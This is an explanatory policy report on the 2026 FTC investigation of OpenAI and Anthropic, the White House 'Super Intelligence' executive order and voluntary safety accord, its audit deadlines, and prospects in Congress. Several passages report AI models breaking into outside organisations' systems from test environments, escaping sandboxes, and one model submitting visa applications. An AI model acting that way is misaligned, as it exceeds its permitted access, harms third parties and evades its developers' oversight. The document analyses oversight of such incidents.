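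Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts conditions that typically last 20 years. The conditions may include regular security audits by an outside firm. Everalbum, for example, had to delete the facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos. If the two sides cannot agree, the FTC can bring the case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction.

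Bot Mutiny, citing ABC News, notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but the agency can generally obtain these only from a company that has violated an earlier order or a specific rule. Facebook, for example, accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated that order. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the FTC to recover customers' losses.

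The main risk for Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore an order that sets requirements for how they test or secure their agents, with large fines for violations. Such an order would be far more binding than any voluntary commitment the White House had obtained from the industry. But it would come after the harm, and it would bind only the companies that signed it or lost in court.

### How the companies responded

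Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered reporters' requests for comment on 30 September. After the subpoenas, OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic in the coverage.

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also said it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, Curi reports. Companies include such warnings partly because shareholders can sue them over serious risks they leave out. The filing shows that Anthropic thought these outcomes possible enough to mention, but it is not an admission that the FTC has a good case.

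### Ordinary enforcement or political pressure?

The companies' own reports that their agents had attacked outsiders gave a consumer-protection agency plenty to investigate. Others took legal action against OpenAI with no known prompting from the FTC. Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction on 28 September, alleging inadequate safety measures, and a public interest law group sued the next day over the Hugging Face breach. Ferguson had already shown an interest in AI. When he opened the chatbot inquiry in 2025, he said it was important to consider the effects on children while keeping the United States in the lead, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025).

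The FTC is also much less independent of the president than it was. Trump ordered independent agencies to accept White House supervision in February 2025 and dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners the following month. Ferguson co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had recently set up to deal with advanced AI. In the week before the subpoenas, the force responded to what Curi's report calls Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by telling the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. Ferguson was therefore helping to run the president's response to Anthropic while leading a supposedly independent investigation of the company.

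Curi writes that the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning about disproportionate scrutiny. The evidence for this is weaker than it first seems, because OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena on the same day. In September, before the force criticised Anthropic, the FTC had said that it planned to question executives at several organisations. The spokesperson named only Anthropic, but people at other companies also received demands.

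It is harder to explain why officials confirmed the investigation at each stage, since the FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential. They confirmed the demands for testimony on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. A reporter may have asked that day, and Anthropic still completed its listing in November. But the FTC could have avoided any appearance of pressure by declining to comment, as it did on most other questions about the case.

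The investigation also gives the administration a talking point against calls for a new AI regulatory framework, Raw Story notes. At a Reuters event in September, Ferguson accused established companies of enlisting Washington to "build a wall and a moat around their existing technologies". He also doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Vance said on the day of the accord that companies had to make products that were safe for consumers, and suggested that the FTC and the Justice Department could step in if they did not.

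The evidence supports this political purpose better than it supports a campaign against Anthropic, and the purpose does not make the investigation improper. An administration can reasonably prefer existing law to new rules, and enforcing that law is the obvious way to show that it is enough. But this preference gives the FTC a reason to be seen acting, whatever its investigators find. Evidence of selective treatment would be stronger if the agency brought a case against Anthropic over conduct it had overlooked at OpenAI or another company.

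## The September accord and its December deadlines

On 29 September 2026, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, Trump had lunch at the White House with the leaders of several large AI companies. That day he signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but gives companies no new duties. He also signed a separate accord with six companies on how developers should control their own models, but the accord has no legal force.

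By the time of the September lunch, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta had joined OpenAI in reporting a testing incident, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. After the lunch, Trump took questions for about half an hour on the White House driveway, with the executives standing behind him. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he compared the accord to "a constitution" and called it "a form of protection".

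### The new name

In Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The old term remains in statutes, existing regulations and contracts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

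The order also keeps the existing legal definition of AI, from section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. An email spam filter probably meets this definition and would therefore count as super intelligence under the order. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI developers usually use the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

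Trump had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. On 4 December he called the new term "much more accurate", though he added that the technology "might be too super" at times. He had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy", but some agencies were still writing "AI" that week.

The order could have a greater effect later. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, it gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can put such a definition into law. Doing so could change the scope of every statute that relies on the current definition, and Wiley names the laws behind federal AI research and NIST's standards work as likely candidates. Until then, the main burden is on companies' lawyers, who have to keep track of two words for the same systems.

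### What the companies promised

The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", although some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Elon Musk also signed. Most reports of the signing listed his company as xAI, but in December the White House listed it as SpaceX, xAI's parent. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

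The signatories declared that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes much of the accord. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four "layers of controls and audits".

#### Internal controls

Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. The monitoring must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

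The accord is broader than the June order, which concerned hacking ability and access to a model before release. It also applies during training. That is an improvement, because the summer's incidents happened while companies were testing their models, and a check shortly before release could have come too late.

The accord does not specify how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must stop training it or withhold it. Two companies could find the same ability in their models, make opposite decisions and both claim to have complied.

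#### An internal team

A team inside each company must make sure that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. Its members are employees, so their influence depends on whether executives listen to them.

The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger, and a new team with no more authority than they had would not have helped much.

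#### An outside auditor

Each company must also have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is the only check by people who do not work for the company or sit on its board. However, TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings.

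Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so this alone does not make the audits worthless. But the accord has no equivalent of the published accounting standards that financial auditors work to, or of regulators' power to punish auditors who sign off on false accounts.

The phrase "operating as intended" is another weakness, because auditors under the accord check whether a control does what the company designed it to do, not whether the design is good enough. Suppose a developer's system is designed to alert staff within 24 hours when an agent leaves its sandbox. If the alert arrives after 20 hours in an auditor's test, the control passes, even though an agent could break into many computers in that time.

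#### A committee of the board

An independent committee of each company's board must receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems. This could help with the weakness of the internal team, because a warning that executives dismiss could still reach the directors, who can normally overrule the executives.

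It will probably help least at companies controlled by one person, such as Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace directors who displease him.

#### Further promises

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. They could eventually use these meetings to fill some of the gaps, for example by agreeing on how quickly a company should detect an escaped agent.

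The signatories acknowledged that the measures may eventually make sense as laws or regulations, but committed to following them in the meantime. This wording does not oblige any company to support a bill, though a signatory would find it awkward to argue later that outside audits are unworkable.

None of the four layers gives a government agency a role in the checking. CAISI can still test models under its own agreements, and the August testing framework remained in place, but neither enforces the accord.

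### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing". He meant that the companies should keep their word, although nobody could take them to court for breaking the accord itself. TechSpot found no mention of consequences for a breach.

A breach could have consequences under other laws. A company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor would risk a deception case from the FTC, though a superficial audit would be much harder to punish. Officials could also pressure the company informally.

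Vance presented the accord as part of a wider policy. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that he spoke that day of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The FTC and the Justice Department would remain in reserve. Developers, who know their models best, write the detailed rules, and the government steps in under existing law when something goes wrong. This division of labour is sensible in principle, but it works less well for the most serious dangers the accord covers, such as help with a biological weapon, because a lawsuit afterwards cannot undo the damage.

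Vance had warned in Paris that established companies might use rules against their competitors. The accord doesn't entirely avoid that danger, because six very large companies will meet to write the standards without any smaller developers. The standards are voluntary, but business customers may come to expect developers to follow them.

The signatories differed about what they had achieved. Amodei, who had been arguing for slower frontier development, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg said its purpose was to assure Americans that the companies' technology was trustworthy. Sacks, who was advising Trump again, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership.

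### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump also said on the driveway that he was considering setting up a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Five days later, on 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. The task force may have replaced the idea of a board.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Ferguson as its other leader and lists Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Sacks among the members. The task force must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

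In October, the task force took its first action, instructing AI companies to report and fix rogue behaviour. The instruction came after a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force warned the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported. The accord does not require companies to report incidents to the government, so within two weeks of the signing, officials were asking for more than the companies had promised, but they did not cite a law that required companies to comply.

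The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting. It also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses;
- control of models and accountability for them.

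Gold counts the 120 days from the adoption of the charter, which would make the main report due on 12 February 2027.

### The meeting of 3 December

The accord had no dates for two months. On 3 December, the task force met representatives of the six companies to set some. Kratsios attended, as did Clayton's vice chairs: Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Anthropic was thus discussing its safety controls with Michael, who had written the Pentagon's memorandum against it, and Ferguson, whose agency was demanding testimony from its executives.

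Semafor broke the news that evening. Its report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes deadlines for "four central goals" of the accord and judges that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The White House then published the commitments on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five dates, because the companies accepted two for their internal controls:

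| Part of the accord | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside audit | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
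| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The December deadlines are useful because they show when a company has failed to keep its commitment. Without them, a company could put off hiring an auditor indefinitely and never break its word. From 1 January, reporters can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

They test very little beyond that. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Companies are also due to hire them a month before the minimum standards have to be in place. This may be deliberate, since an experienced auditor could help a company write sensible standards, but the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped write. When the board committees meet in January, they may have no audit to read and only a few days' experience of the new standards.

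The standards are "internal", so there could be six different sets. The commitment on board meetings is also weaker than the rest. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that companies "committed to" having the standards in place but "will aim" to hold the meetings.

The meeting also covered AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. Officials and companies repeated the government's view that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The task force had evidently become a place to deal with urgent security problems, and that role may prove as useful as its oversight of the accord.

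### Should the companies police themselves?

Most of the objections to the accord concern incentives. A developer that finds a serious problem in a model has to choose between a costly delay and a release that its competitors may be about to match. Under the accord, its own staff look for the problem, an auditor it has hired checks their work, and its own directors decide whether the response is good enough, all possibly without the public ever hearing about it.

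The critics have some public support. In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

The poll took place before the signing, so it does not measure opinion of the accord. These two questions also don't measure whether people would prefer a law to a voluntary agreement. Someone who thinks companies have done too little might be satisfied if they now did more voluntarily. Still, "trust the companies" is a difficult message when nearly three-quarters of voters worry that the companies have fallen short.

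Critics can also point to the $25 million that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife together gave in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not explain the accord's terms very well, because Anthropic, which had been fighting the administration all year, signed the same document. It is more relevant to why the administration preferred voluntary terms, though Trump and Vance had opposed new AI rules well before the companies' models began escaping.

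The best argument for a voluntary agreement is speed. The companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If they meet the January deadlines, they will have written standards about six months after the attack. When they signed, Congress had been arguing over a national AI law for at least a year without passing one. Requirements set by statute also tend to go out of date, whereas companies can revise their standards as soon as a new kind of failure appears.

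Speed was a good reason to sign an accord in September, but it does not justify relying on the accord alone. Companies can loosen voluntary standards as quickly as they tighten them, and developers outside the six have promised nothing. A short law could fix the parts that should not change, such as who may act as an auditor and whether the findings become public, and leave the technical details to be revised later.

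### The next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. They will not need Trump's approval to choose which hearings committees hold or to subpoena documents and testimony.

Democrats seem likely to begin with their 2026 complaints about private letters to companies, the legal basis for export controls and secret testing rules. Committees could demand the text of the testing framework and the correspondence behind the Fable 5 order. They could also ask the six companies for their auditors' reports, which would partly make up for the lack of a duty to publish them. Companies and officials could resist in court, but refusing publicly would embarrass them so soon after they promised independent scrutiny.

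Legislation is much harder. Congress would have to pass a law to make audits compulsory, set penalties for breaches, require developers to report incidents or give CAISI power to block a release. Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would probably need Republican votes just to get a bill to the president.

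Some of that help may be available. In June, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The same week, OpenAI proposed its own framework, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology. In the spring, Steve Bannon and dozens of other conservatives had called for mandatory testing. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends will expire, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

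Going by his record, Trump would probably veto any strong bill, but he might not, because he also wants things from Congress. He has asked it to put "Super Intelligence" into law, and he still lacks the ban on state AI laws that he has sought since 2025. Democrats could offer some limits on state laws in return for federal safety requirements, although many of them would dislike the trade. They could also attach AI measures to the annual defence or spending bills, which Trump would have to sign or veto as a whole. More money for CAISI would be one of the easier requests, since the administration relies on the agency's tests.
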